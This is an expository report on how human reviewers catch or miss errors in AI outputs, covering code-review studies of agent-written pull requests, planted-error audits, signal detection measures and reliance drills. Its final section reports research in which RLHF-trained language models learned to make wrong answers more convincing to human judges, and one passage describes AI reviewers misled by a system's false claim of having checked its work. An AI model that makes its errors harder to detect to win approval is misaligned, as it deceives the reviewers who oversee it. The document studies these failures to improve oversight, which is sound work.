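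The published rate has to fit the decision. When a radiologist dismisses a warning, the useful figure is the share of warnings that are false. Suppose 2% of scans show a bleed, and the AI flags 90% of those and 10% of the scans without one. In 1,000 scans it will raise 18 correct warnings and 98 false ones, so 84% of its warnings are false. A juror who heard only that the AI is "90% accurate" would get a very different impression of a radiologist who dismissed a warning.

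Error rates are weaker grounds for rejecting a warning than a failed check, because they apply equally to every warning, including the correct ones. They can also excuse a reviewer who accepted a wrong output, as they did in the brain case. If they reduce the blame equally for accepting wrong outputs and rejecting correct ones, juries will be more lenient with radiologists, but radiologists will have no more reason to overrule the AI.

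## Whether reviewers have time to reject: evidence from code review

Good grounds for rejecting an output help only reviewers who have time to look for them. One view is that design makes little difference to overloaded reviewers, who will approve a well-designed output as quickly as a poor one. The opposite view is that design matters most under time pressure, because a reviewer with two minutes can make a check that takes one minute but not one that takes ten. Code review has the largest record of how people handle AI outputs at work, because software platforms store proposed changes with the comments and decisions on them.

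Programmers usually propose changes to a shared project by submitting a pull request, which waits for approval. Reviewers see a diff, which lists the lines added and removed. They can comment, ask for revisions, close the pull request, or merge it, which makes the change part of the project. Software runs the project's tests and reports any failures. AI coding agents now write and submit pull requests themselves.

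### Few recorded human reviews

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests to popular GitHub projects. They found that 61% had no recorded review, 23% were reviewed only by AI systems, and people took part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

Someone may still have looked at some of the 61%. A maintainer, one of the people who run a project, can read a diff and merge it without commenting, and the researchers counted such cases as unreviewed. The person who gave the agent its task may also have read the code before it became a pull request.

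People took part in reviewing 30.1% of agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones in projects where the researchers could compare the two, so the figures do not show that people neglect code because an AI wrote it. In the remaining projects, people took part in reviewing only about 10% of agent-written pull requests, calculated by subtraction. The low overall figure therefore comes largely from projects where the researchers could not make this comparison.

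On agent-written pull requests, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a formatting error, compared with 2% on human-written ones. The researchers put most other comments in a single category that covers both detailed criticism and remarks like "lgtm" (looks good to me), so even a recorded human comment is weak evidence of a careful review.

### Why studies of the same data disagree

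Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Communicate*, studied the same 33,596 pull requests and found feedback on 22% of them, not 16%, after removing automated accounts. The difference probably comes from what each team counted. The public dataset, AIDev, stores comments and reviews in three tables, and Watanabe's team used all three. Duma and colleagues report 39,122 comments, exactly the number in one table, so they seem to have left out the other two, which would make their 61% too high.

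Even 22% may be too low. Watanabe's team also removed 13,781 records with no text, which may include approvals that came without a comment.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. This is compatible with the finding by Duma's team that people take part equally often in reviews of both, since their exchanges about the AI's code could be longer when they do take part.

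### What goes with a merge

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) compares the 71% of AI coding agents' pull requests that maintainers merged with the rest. If you pick one merged and one unmerged pull request at random, the unmerged one is more likely to be larger, by 17 percentage points, and more likely to have more failed checks, by 24 points.

In a statistical model, each additional failed check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. For a pull request with a 71% chance of merging, one failed check would reduce the chance to about 68%, and five would reduce it to 53%. Size mattered much less. The model's coefficient implies that 1,000 extra lines lower the odds by only 0.3%, although the article reports a drop of about 1% per line.

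These results don't show that size or failed checks caused reviewers to reject anything. OpenAI's Codex wrote 75% of the merged pull requests but only 40% of the unmerged ones, and it tends to make smaller changes than the other four agents. The statistical model doesn't control for which agent wrote the pull request, so anything else that sets Codex or its users apart could make small changes look easier to merge.

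Causation may also run the other way, because the researchers counted failed checks on the final version of each pull request. Maintainers who want a change have a reason to get its failures fixed before they merge it, while failures in a change they don't want may go unfixed.

Structured descriptions raise the same problem. Codex was the only agent that often used headings and lists, and its pull requests reached a decision in a median of 0.02 hours (about 72 seconds), compared with 13 hours for GitHub Copilot's. Headings are unlikely to explain that gap, because someone who decides within 72 seconds has probably seen the code before or isn't reading much of it. Watanabe and colleagues acknowledge that simpler changes or better code could explain the association, and they claim no causal effect.

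A pull request can go unmerged without being rejected. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 unmerged pull requests and looked for the main reason each had failed.

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human interaction | 228 |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 |
| Failed automated checks | 99 |
| Wrong or incomplete code | 34 |
| Unwanted feature | 24 |
| Other | 35 |
| No longer accessible | 38 |

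Excluding pull requests that people ignored or that had disappeared, 72% failed because of a duplicate or a failed check, which anyone can confirm in moments. Only 10% failed mainly because the code was wrong or incomplete in some other way. This fits the idea that busy reviewers reject what is easy to reject. The sample can't show how many errors they missed, because it excludes wrong changes that maintainers merged.

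### How reviewers say they treat AI-written changes

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, asked 239 software practitioners in 31 countries how they review human-written and AI-written pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* describes an identical sample, so the two October 2026 articles appear to report one survey.

| Respondents' answers | Human-written | AI-written |
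|---|---|---|
| Ask for clarification of complicated logic | 70.9% | 50.0% |
| Run or inspect tests of that logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
| Rewrite at least part of it to check it | 11.1% | 20.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block the change if still unsure | 19.4% | 43.9% |
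| Pause the review if ownership is unclear | 14.6% | 29.3% |

Respondents used tests more for AI-written changes but were less willing to approve changes based on them. These findings are compatible, because a test can help a reviewer explore the code and still miss the behaviour that matters. Some complained of AI-written tests that were shallow or could never fail.

A few people wrote that they would reject an AI-written change until a human explained or implemented it. Only 15 people commented on that question, so we can't tell from the survey how common this is.

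Respondents often complained about workload. Since AI-written pull requests became common in their projects, 78% had seen an increase in the number they needed to review. One objected to a submission that "saves the author ten minutes and costs the reviewer an hour". Many would defer or skip a pull request without judging the code: 65% if it had a vague AI-written description, 51% if it was very large and the author had not broken it down, and 51% if it changed behaviour without tests. These refusals take little effort and are easy to defend, since anyone can see that the tests are missing, but they will also turn away some sound code.

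People may be less strict in practice than they report. The survey always asked about human-written changes first, which may have encouraged different answers for AI-written ones. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 users of AI coding tools, only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code before running it. All but one respondent had at some point accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug, though careful readers reported such bugs less often. The respondents were mostly describing code they had requested themselves.

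### When no author can answer

Asking a question is one of the easiest ways for a reviewer to hold up a change. "What happens if this list is empty?" takes less than a minute to ask, and the author has to work out the answer. The author may explain why the list can't be empty, or may realise that the code will crash. Either way, the reviewer finds out whether someone has considered the case.

An unusual line of code may be a mistake or a deliberate response to an old problem, and the diff often doesn't show which. If an agent wrote the code, the person who submitted it may not know either. As one of Rahman's respondents put it, "there's no author intent to appeal to". The reviewer then has to work out the answer herself, block the change, or approve it without an answer.

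The agent can also answer questions and redo its work in minutes, and the reviewer doesn't have to worry about offending it. The many instructions to agents in Duma's data suggest that this makes some rejections easier. But the agent's explanation is another AI output to check. Like the written reasons for a diagnosis, it helps the reviewer find an error only if they can test it against something independent, such as the project's requirements or a run of the program.

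Reviewers also use comments to teach. Rahman and colleagues report that 28% of the 195 people who gave a substantive answer about communication described a shift towards blunter or less educational feedback on AI-written changes. Teaching a colleague can improve her next pull request, but a comment to an agent may have no lasting effect unless someone adds it to the agent's standing instructions.

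The loss continues after the merge, when someone has to repair code that nobody understood. Rahman and colleagues call this "understanding and ownership debt", though their survey did not measure whether it builds up. The share of respondents who valued a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" rose from 16% for human-written changes to 34% for AI-written ones, while interest in a named maintenance owner stayed at about 13%.

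### Planted defects

Repository data can't show which approved changes were wrong. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, therefore planted 48 defects in 12 programs of 75 to 528 lines. The defects ranged from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic errors. The researchers avoided obvious ones, such as bugs that crash the program.

The researchers analyzed 72 reviews by 29 developers. For a third of the reviews, the developers worked without AI. For another third, they started from a GPT-4 review that they could edit, extend or discard. For the rest, they started from a complete review that listed every planted defect. The researchers had written this review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was generated automatically.

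| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defects reported, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Total time, median | 37 min | 42 min | 50 min |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted defects on average. Developers added very little to this, reporting 50%. They would have reported about 71% if they had also found half of the defects that GPT-4 missed.

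Tufano and colleagues suggest that the AI's review drew developers' attention to the lines it mentioned. The comments support this: developers who started from GPT-4's review tended to comment on the same lines as one another, while the comments of those working alone were more spread out. A project that relies on two reviewers would then gain less from the second reviewer. But GPT-4 may also have found the easy defects that developers would have found anyway, which would produce the same 50% without any narrowing of attention.

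The AI's review saved no time. Developers had to read each comment and compare it with the code, even when every comment was right. They took longer with the AI's review than without it, though the differences were not statistically significant.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit or a serious harm. GPT-4's review could plausibly have halved or doubled the odds of finding a defect, according to the researchers' statistical model. GPT-4 is also an old model, and developers have since trained models to criticize code. The researchers didn't plant false comments in the reviews, so the experiment shows how reviewers deal with an AI's omissions but not whether they reject its false alarms.

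Developers without AI spent a median of 37 minutes reviewing a small program and missed half of the defects. At that pace, a reviewer doing nothing else could get through about 13 such programs in an eight-hour day. More time would help a reviewer who now spends 72 seconds, but would not be enough on its own.

Tufano's team describe two earlier experiments in which presentation affected what reviewers found. In one, 106 participants were more likely to find a defect if its file came early in the review. In the other, existing comments from other reviewers helped the 85 participants find particular kinds of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. Directing reviewers' attention to the right place therefore seems to help.

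*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing whether reviewers miss errors in AI-written code. The researchers asked 385 participants to review a code change that included a proposed revision, which they could accept or reject. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the revision was correct, and whether it was labelled as written by a human or an AI.

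People accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect, nor did it change the effect of complexity. This agrees with the finding that most of the Greek teachers' error remained whichever label they saw. It also suggests that the distrust Rahman's respondents reported may not carry over to decisions about particular code. The evidence on labels is mixed, however, since Rahman and colleagues cite a study of 28 students who checked and repaired code more thoroughly when they knew an AI had written it.

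None of these experiments varied how much time reviewers had, so they can't show whether a better format helps more or less when reviewers are rushed. A direct test would give developers the same defects in two formats, with either five minutes or thirty to find them.

### Making a change easier to refuse

The evidence best supports keeping changes small and separate. Singh's result concerns complexity rather than length, but a change that does only one thing is usually simpler. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), a controlled experiment, also concluded that separating changes helps reviewers.

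Submitting changes separately lets a reviewer reject one without losing the rest. Suppose an agent makes 500 independent changes and 10% are wrong. If it submits them in random bundles of five, about 41% of the bundles will contain at least one error. A perfect reviewer who must accept or reject whole bundles will reject about 205 changes, 155 of them sound. If the agent submits each change separately, she will reject only the 50 wrong ones. But this requires 500 decisions instead of 100, and a reviewer may miss errors that appear only when two changes work together.

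Tests give a reviewer grounds for rejection that others will accept, but only if they fail when a change is wrong. One of Tufano's planted defects made a program convert numbers to base 8 instead of hexadecimal (base 16). GPT-4's review missed it. A test that converts 7 would miss it too, because 7 is written the same way in both bases. A test that converts 255 would fail, because the program would return 377 instead of FF.

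For a bug fix, the agent can show that a new test works by running it on the old code, where it should fail, and on the new code, where it should pass. Some of Rahman's respondents asked for this. These runs don't help if the agent has misunderstood the task, because the test may then check for the wrong result. Someone other than the agent should therefore decide what the right result is, at least for the riskiest behaviour.

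When reviewers can't ask the author about a change, they can learn some of what they need from stated assumptions. If the description includes "assumes that every customer has an email address", a reviewer who knows of customers without one can reject the change in a sentence. The diff alone might not remind the reviewer of those customers. The evidence that stated assumptions help is mostly about what people say they want. A clear statement of intent and constraints was still the most popular aid for AI-written changes, chosen by 48%. An agent will also leave out assumptions it doesn't recognise as assumptions, so a short list doesn't mean the change makes few of them.

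If a change is easy to reverse, a project can still reject it after merging, provided somebody notices the error. A maintainer can undo a small, separate change with little effort, but later work may already depend on parts of a large one. In Lijo's model of checking time, less checking is justified when mistakes are less harmful, so more of them would get through. That trade-off is sensible for the colour of a button but poor for code that deletes records or exposes passwords, because undoing the change does not undo the harm.

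## Measuring rejection with planted errors

Records of approved code, letters or diagnoses rarely show which ones were wrong, so they can't show how well reviewers reject errors. An organisation can measure this with a planted-error audit, in which it mixes deliberately wrong outputs into a reviewer's work and counts how many she rejects. It also has to count how many correct outputs she rejects, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

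Many studies of reliance count only how often people accept an AI's advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this count includes people who already agreed with the AI.

### Discrimination and distrust

In signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, each output looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer. Wrong outputs look more suspicious on average than right ones, but the two groups overlap. She rejects any output that looks more suspicious than her cut-off. Discrimination (d′) is the difference between the average suspiciousness of wrong and right outputs, in standard deviations. The criterion (c) is the position of her cut-off relative to the midpoint between those two averages.

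Let *H* be the share of wrong items she rejects and *F* the share of right items she rejects. Then:

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½ × [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who rejects right and wrong items equally often has a d′ of 0. A lower c means she rejects more of both.

The exam proctors who reviewed fabricated cheating alerts provide a worked example.

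| | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated alerts rejected (*H*) | 50%, z = 0 | 71%, z = 0.55 |
| Genuine alerts rejected (*F*) | 9%, z = −1.34 | 13%, z = −1.13 |
| **d′** | 1.34 | 1.68 |
| **c** | 0.67 | 0.29 |

Both the proctors' discrimination and their readiness to reject changed. They rejected 71% of the fabricated alerts and 13% of the genuine ones. If they had only become stricter, with d′ still at 1.34, they would have rejected about 22% of the genuine alerts while rejecting the same share of fabricated ones.

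The calculation assumes that every genuine alert is correct, which Belzak and colleagues could not verify. The rates are also estimates from a statistical model. If each of the 170 fabricated alerts in each study received one independent decision, the 0.34 rise in d′ has a margin of error of about ±0.27 from chance alone, before allowing for uncertainty about the genuine alerts, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

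Overall accuracy can hide such changes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses the same two measures to show that people can perform similarly with different AI designs while setting different cut-offs.

### When d′ misleads

The formula for d′ assumes that suspicion varies as much among wrong outputs as among right ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this assumption fails in airport screening. They had 31 professional screeners inspect 128 images, sometimes deciding as usual and sometimes following an instruction to report threats more readily. The instruction should have changed only the criterion, but d′ also fell.

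Threats probably vary more than harmless bags do, since some are obvious and others nearly invisible. Planted errors in AI outputs may vary in the same way. If they do, an organisation that used only d′ could conclude that a warning had made reviewers worse at spotting errors when it had only made them stricter.

Sterchi and colleagues recommend also reporting a measure called *d*ₐ:

*d*ₐ = √(2/(1 + *s*²)) × [z(*H*) − *s* × z(*F*)]

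Here *s* is the standard deviation among right items divided by the standard deviation among wrong ones. For baggage images they suggest 0.5. With that value, the proctors' score rises from 0.85 to 1.41, so the conclusion that they improved doesn't depend on the equal-variance assumption.

A rate of 0% or 100% causes a different problem, because its z-value is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the usual correction, which adds a half to the number of rejections and one to the number of items. A reviewer who rejects ten out of ten errors then has a corrected rate of 10.5/11, or 95%.

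### The best criterion depends on the error rate

The same paper gives a rule for where a reviewer should set her cut-off. She should reject an output if its level of suspicion is more than β times as likely among wrong outputs as among right ones, where

β = (share right / share wrong) × (harm of a wrongful rejection / harm of a missed error)

Under the equal-variance assumption, the best criterion is c = ln(β)/d′. Suppose a missed error does nine times as much harm as a wrongful rejection, and the reviewer has a d′ of 1.68. If 10% of outputs are wrong, β is 1 and the best c is 0. At that criterion, she will catch 80% of errors and reject 20% of sound outputs. If only 1% are wrong, β is 11 and the best c is 1.43, so she will catch 28% of errors and reject about 1% of sound outputs.

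A low catch rate can therefore be a sensible response to rare errors, and pressing this reviewer to reject more would do more harm than good. She needs outputs that make errors easier to tell apart from correct work. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports the related result that following advice more readily helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate.

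### Running an audit

Suppose a clinic wants to know whether physicians reject more wrong drafts when the screen shows the relevant line of the patient's record next to each claim. It could proceed as follows:

1. Collect mistakes that the AI has really made, including omissions. Put one into each of several sound drafts and leave other drafts unchanged.
2. Ask two clinicians who will not be tested to confirm that every altered draft is wrong and every unaltered draft is right.
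3. Prepare each draft with and without the line from the record, changing nothing else, and choose at random which version a physician sees.
4. Mix the drafts into ordinary work in an unpredictable order. Hide from the physicians which drafts contain errors, and from the scorers which version each physician saw.
5. Record the decision, the time it took, the reason and whether any edit removed the error.
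6. Stop every altered draft before it reaches a patient, and make sure that the patient still gets a sound reply on time.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, also compares a neutral request with an explicit request to look for errors. The same comparison could help distinguish human reviewers who can't find an error from those who don't look for one.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows why an audit should change one property at a time and include correct items. Five AI reviewers judged restaurant recommendations against a customer's criteria. Each wrong recommendation broke one criterion, and a displayed customer review always revealed the problem. The researchers varied the recommending system's account of its own checking, from no account to a detailed one that falsely claimed the system had checked the broken criterion.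 Separately, they varied whether labels linked each customer review to a restaurant.

The AI reviewers rejected over 99% of wrong recommendations whether or not they saw an account. But the most susceptible model rejected 58% of correct recommendations when it saw no account and 96% when it saw the most detailed one. A researcher who counted only planted errors would have found that accounts had almost no effect. The rejection rates of the two frontier models in the test barely changed, and people may respond differently from either group of models.

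Recording reviewers' reasons prevents an audit from counting rejections that were right by luck. In *Telling Students to Evaluate Does Not Make It Happen*, Fan and Chang (2026) gave 639 students an AI-written report of about 1,200 words with 12 planted errors. Four were false or misattributed citations, four were logical fallacies and four were conclusions that the evidence did not support. A student was credited with catching an error only if their explanation identified the fault.

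Students' satisfaction had almost no correlation with how many errors they caught (0.015), so a satisfaction survey cannot replace an audit. However, only one person scored each response, so the researchers could not measure agreement between scorers.

### Measuring whether rejections are cheap and credible

Neither d′ nor c measures how much effort a rejection takes or whether it would be upheld. The two measures below are proposals, not established practice.

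To measure how quickly reviewers reject wrong outputs, an auditor could record the share of all planted errors that they reject for the right reason within a fixed time of opening the output, such as two minutes. This share counts missed errors as failures. The average time to a correct rejection would mislead on its own, because a reviewer who catches only obvious errors will be quick.

To measure credibility, a second reviewer could examine each rejected output and the first reviewer's reasons, without knowing whether the output contained a planted error. The auditor would calculate the share of rejections the second reviewer upholds, separately for wrong and right outputs. If she upholds 90% of justified rejections and 30% of wrongful ones, the reasons help her tell them apart. If she upholds 90% of both, she may be deferring to the first reviewer.

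### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose reviewers reject a share *p*₁ of wrong outputs in one format and *p*₂ in another, and *p̄* is the average of the two. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

independent items.

| Rejection rates to tell apart | Items per group |
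|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 39 |
| 50% and 70% | 93 |
| 50% and 60% | 390 |
| 9% and 13% | 960 |

The last row corresponds to the rise in the proctors' rejections of genuine alerts. An audit with 93 wrong and 93 right items per group could detect a large improvement in catching errors but would probably miss that rise in wrongful rejections. Right items are easier to find because most ordinary work is right, but someone still has to verify them.

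A perfect score on a small audit is weak evidence that a reviewer rarely misses errors. If she catches all *n* independent planted errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on her miss rate is about 3/*n*. This "rule of three" comes from solving (1 − *m*)^*n* = 0.05 for the miss rate *m*. Catching all of 30 planted errors gives a limit of about 10%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 300 errors without a miss.

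These numbers assume that every judgment is independent, but several judgments by one person are not. A careless reviewer will probably miss several errors. If different people use each format and everyone judges *k* planted errors, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*k* − 1) × ρ

where ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's judgments are. With ten errors per reviewer and a ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each format needs about 177 judgments instead of 93, or 18 reviewers. The clinic can reduce this number by showing every physician both formats on different drafts, because differences in general skill then largely cancel out.

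The analysis also needs to account for repeated items. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 judgments on only 19 tasks, so they treated the task as the unit in their main analysis. Thousands more judgments of those tasks would reveal little about other kinds of error.

### What airports have learned

Airports plant errors on a large scale. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes plans for software that would insert fake threats into X-ray images of baggage and record each screener's responses for US aviation officials. This method is called threat image projection. Current versions typically add a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1–4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the image was a test.

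In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million such tests of 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The screeners knew the airport monitored them this way. The researchers asked how many tests it takes to measure one person reliably. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than chance.

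| Reliability | Tests per screener in six months |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93–189 |
| 0.8 | 159–324 |
| 0.9 | 357–728 |

A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. If a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8. In the last six months of the study, more than half of the screeners saw too few test images for their scores to reach even 0.7 reliability.

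The number needed doubled over the four years because the average detection rate rose to around 90% or more, which left little difference between good and very good screeners. The screeners may have become more skilled, or may have learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

The scores predicted performance with real objects. In almost 1,200 covert tests, people tried to carry weapons or other prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose detection rate on projected images was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected ones. Planted errors can therefore be used to rank reviewers or designs, but they don't give the rate at which real errors get through.

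Buser and colleagues could not calculate d′ because they had no usable count of false alarms. The airport's records counted mistaken suspicions together with bags that broke other rules, such as the limit on liquids. Airports could solve this by inserting prepared images of whole bags, some with threats and some without.

### Rare errors

An audit that contains many errors may make reviewers look better than they are. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of images with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a laboratory, where half of the images showed cancer and the radiologists knew they were in a study.

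The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy images in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates give a c of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, so the radiologists were more willing to report cancer in the laboratory, where it was more common. Their d′ was higher in the laboratory (1.79 against 1.37), but this difference could also be due to chance. The comparison can't separate the effect of rarity from the effect of knowing about the test.

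Other experiments suggest that rarity shifts people's criterion for reporting a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people became much less ready to report one, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

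Better AI could produce the same effect by making errors rarer. In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, a simulated model drew boxes around letters it identified as targets. As its accuracy rose, people became more likely to accept boxes drawn around the wrong letter.

A realistic audit therefore has to keep planted errors rare, which makes it slow. If planted errors make up 1% of items, testing each format with 93 of them takes 9,300 reviews. A quick test with more frequent errors can still compare two formats, but the clinic shouldn't expect the same catch rate in daily work.

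In Caruso's analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after every item whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Some experiments have produced the opposite shift with feedback that exaggerated misses. Telling reviewers about the planted errors they missed could therefore make them more willing to reject, even if it doesn't make them better at finding errors.

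### Errors that look planted

Reviewers may learn to spot signs that an error was planted instead of the error itself. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. The screeners judged that 24% of the images contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. About a third had at least one of these problems. The share was 65% when the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it was projected onto a bag.

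Planted errors in text can have similar flaws. A wrong dose may stand out because the next paragraph still refers to the right one. To test AI reviewers, *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used language models to insert errors that undermined the main claims of scientific papers, then removed any error that the model that inserted it judged too easy or could find itself. Only 7% of GPT-5's errors and 39% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's remained. The best model in the final test, also GPT-5, found 39.1% of the errors within ten guesses. This figure would have been higher with the easier errors left in, so it reflects the difficulty of the test as much as the skill of the model.

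For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. AI systems found almost all the errors in the first set, so Litvak made the set harder, partly by deleting important information. The best system then caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all omissions, such as a missing statement that the researchers had reported every measure.

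People may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) notes that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. They still missed most omissions, so an audit that planted only false statements would overlook much of the problem.

Litvak did not measure false alarms, and systems that made more comments tended to catch more errors. GPT-5.5 caught 71 errors with 512 comments, while the weakest system caught 30 with 125. Some of the extra comments may have described real faults in the original papers. Unless someone checks them, we can't tell whether the systems that caught more errors were more discerning or just more critical.

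*To Err Is Human* (2025) shows how to fill this gap by combining planted and natural errors. An AI checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes. Researchers also examined 316 mistakes it reported in real papers and confirmed 263 (83%). The planted errors show how many mistakes the checker misses, while the natural ones show how often its objections are justified.

An organisation can also track the natural errors it discovers later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record each defect in AI-written work, what kind of human review the work received, and whether someone found the defect during review, before release or afterwards. These records contain real errors in their natural proportions, but they omit errors that nobody notices. Comparing them with the planted errors would show which kinds of mistake the audit leaves out.

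### Testing staff without telling them when

*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes regular tests for people who use AI at work. In a reliance drill, the organisation secretly worsens the AI's advice and checks whether the user follows it. The paper compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees.

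The proposed drill has five steps: decide how to impair the AI, assess the risks, run the drill, check for harm, and correct any overreliance. In a medical example, about one AI-drafted email in a thousand contains a small but important mistake. The software blocks all of the doctors' outgoing email during the drill, but a doctor with an urgent reply can suspend the drill. A doctor who tries to send the faulty draft gets a warning. If many doctors do so, they might be given a course.

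Even if the email is blocked, a doctor who believes the draft might phone the patient or change a prescription before anyone stops her. Hunter and colleagues consider live drills unacceptable in some settings, such as the command of nuclear weapons, and would run drills there only in training exercises.

In the drill as described, a doctor passes by rejecting the faulty draft, so one who distrusts every draft will always pass. Hunter and colleagues recognise that users may become too sceptical and recommend a debriefing, but the organisation would need to count how often doctors reject sound drafts to find out whether this had happened.

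A single drill is also weak evidence about one person. A doctor who catches 70% of errors will fail three drills in ten. If she reviews 40 drafts a day and one in a thousand has a planted error, she will see one about every 25 working days. She would need more than nine years to complete even the 93 tests that gave a reliability of 0.7 at the airport. Fifty such doctors would see two planted errors a day between them, so the clinic could compare two formats in under five months, before allowing for repeated judgments. Audits at this rate are therefore much better for comparing designs than for assessing individual doctors.

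Hunter and colleagues have also outlined a trial of drills with at least 150 medical students. One group would answer questions alone, another with AI advice, and a third with the same advice plus one or two drills with feedback. The trial would show whether drills reduce overreliance or just make people reject more good advice.

Hunter and colleagues warn that secret audits may make staff anxious about being tricked at any moment, or lead them to use AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. An organisation can reduce the deception by telling reviewers that audits happen, but not when. Evans's radiologists had all agreed in writing to take part, and none of those reading in the clinic reported recognising an inserted case. The software told them a case was inserted only if they tried to file an abnormal report on it.

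Reviewers who know about an audit may check more carefully. If the audits are permanent, patients benefit from that extra care and the measured catch rate is realistic, but a single month-long audit may overstate how many errors reviewers catch afterward. Reviewers may also start to treat a suspicious output as just another test. Buser and colleagues warn that a baggage screener may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the software reports that it contains no planted threat. Whoever receives a rejection should therefore investigate it as a real error until the audit's records show that the error was planted.

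## Training models to produce outputs that can be rejected

An organisation can use planted-error audits to find out which outputs its reviewers can reject. A developer can also train a model to write outputs of that kind. Ordinary training on human judgments tends to make outputs harder to reject, because it rewards a model whenever a person approves, even if that person has missed an error.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The scores can rise because the model makes fewer errors, or because its errors are harder for people to notice.

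### Training on approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested which of these happens. They trained small language models on two tasks and had people judge outputs from before and after training. In one task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a long passage, and could read the model's argument for it. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it.

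For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one based on people's judgments of such arguments and one on general chatbot ratings. They had too few human ratings of programs, so they rewarded each program for passing the two simplest tests, which roughly matched human judgments.

| Training reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before | After | All outputs misjudged, before | After |
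|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The figures for accepted wrong outputs cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the errors had become harder to notice, not just more common. Approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while correctness barely improved. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they had not become careless.

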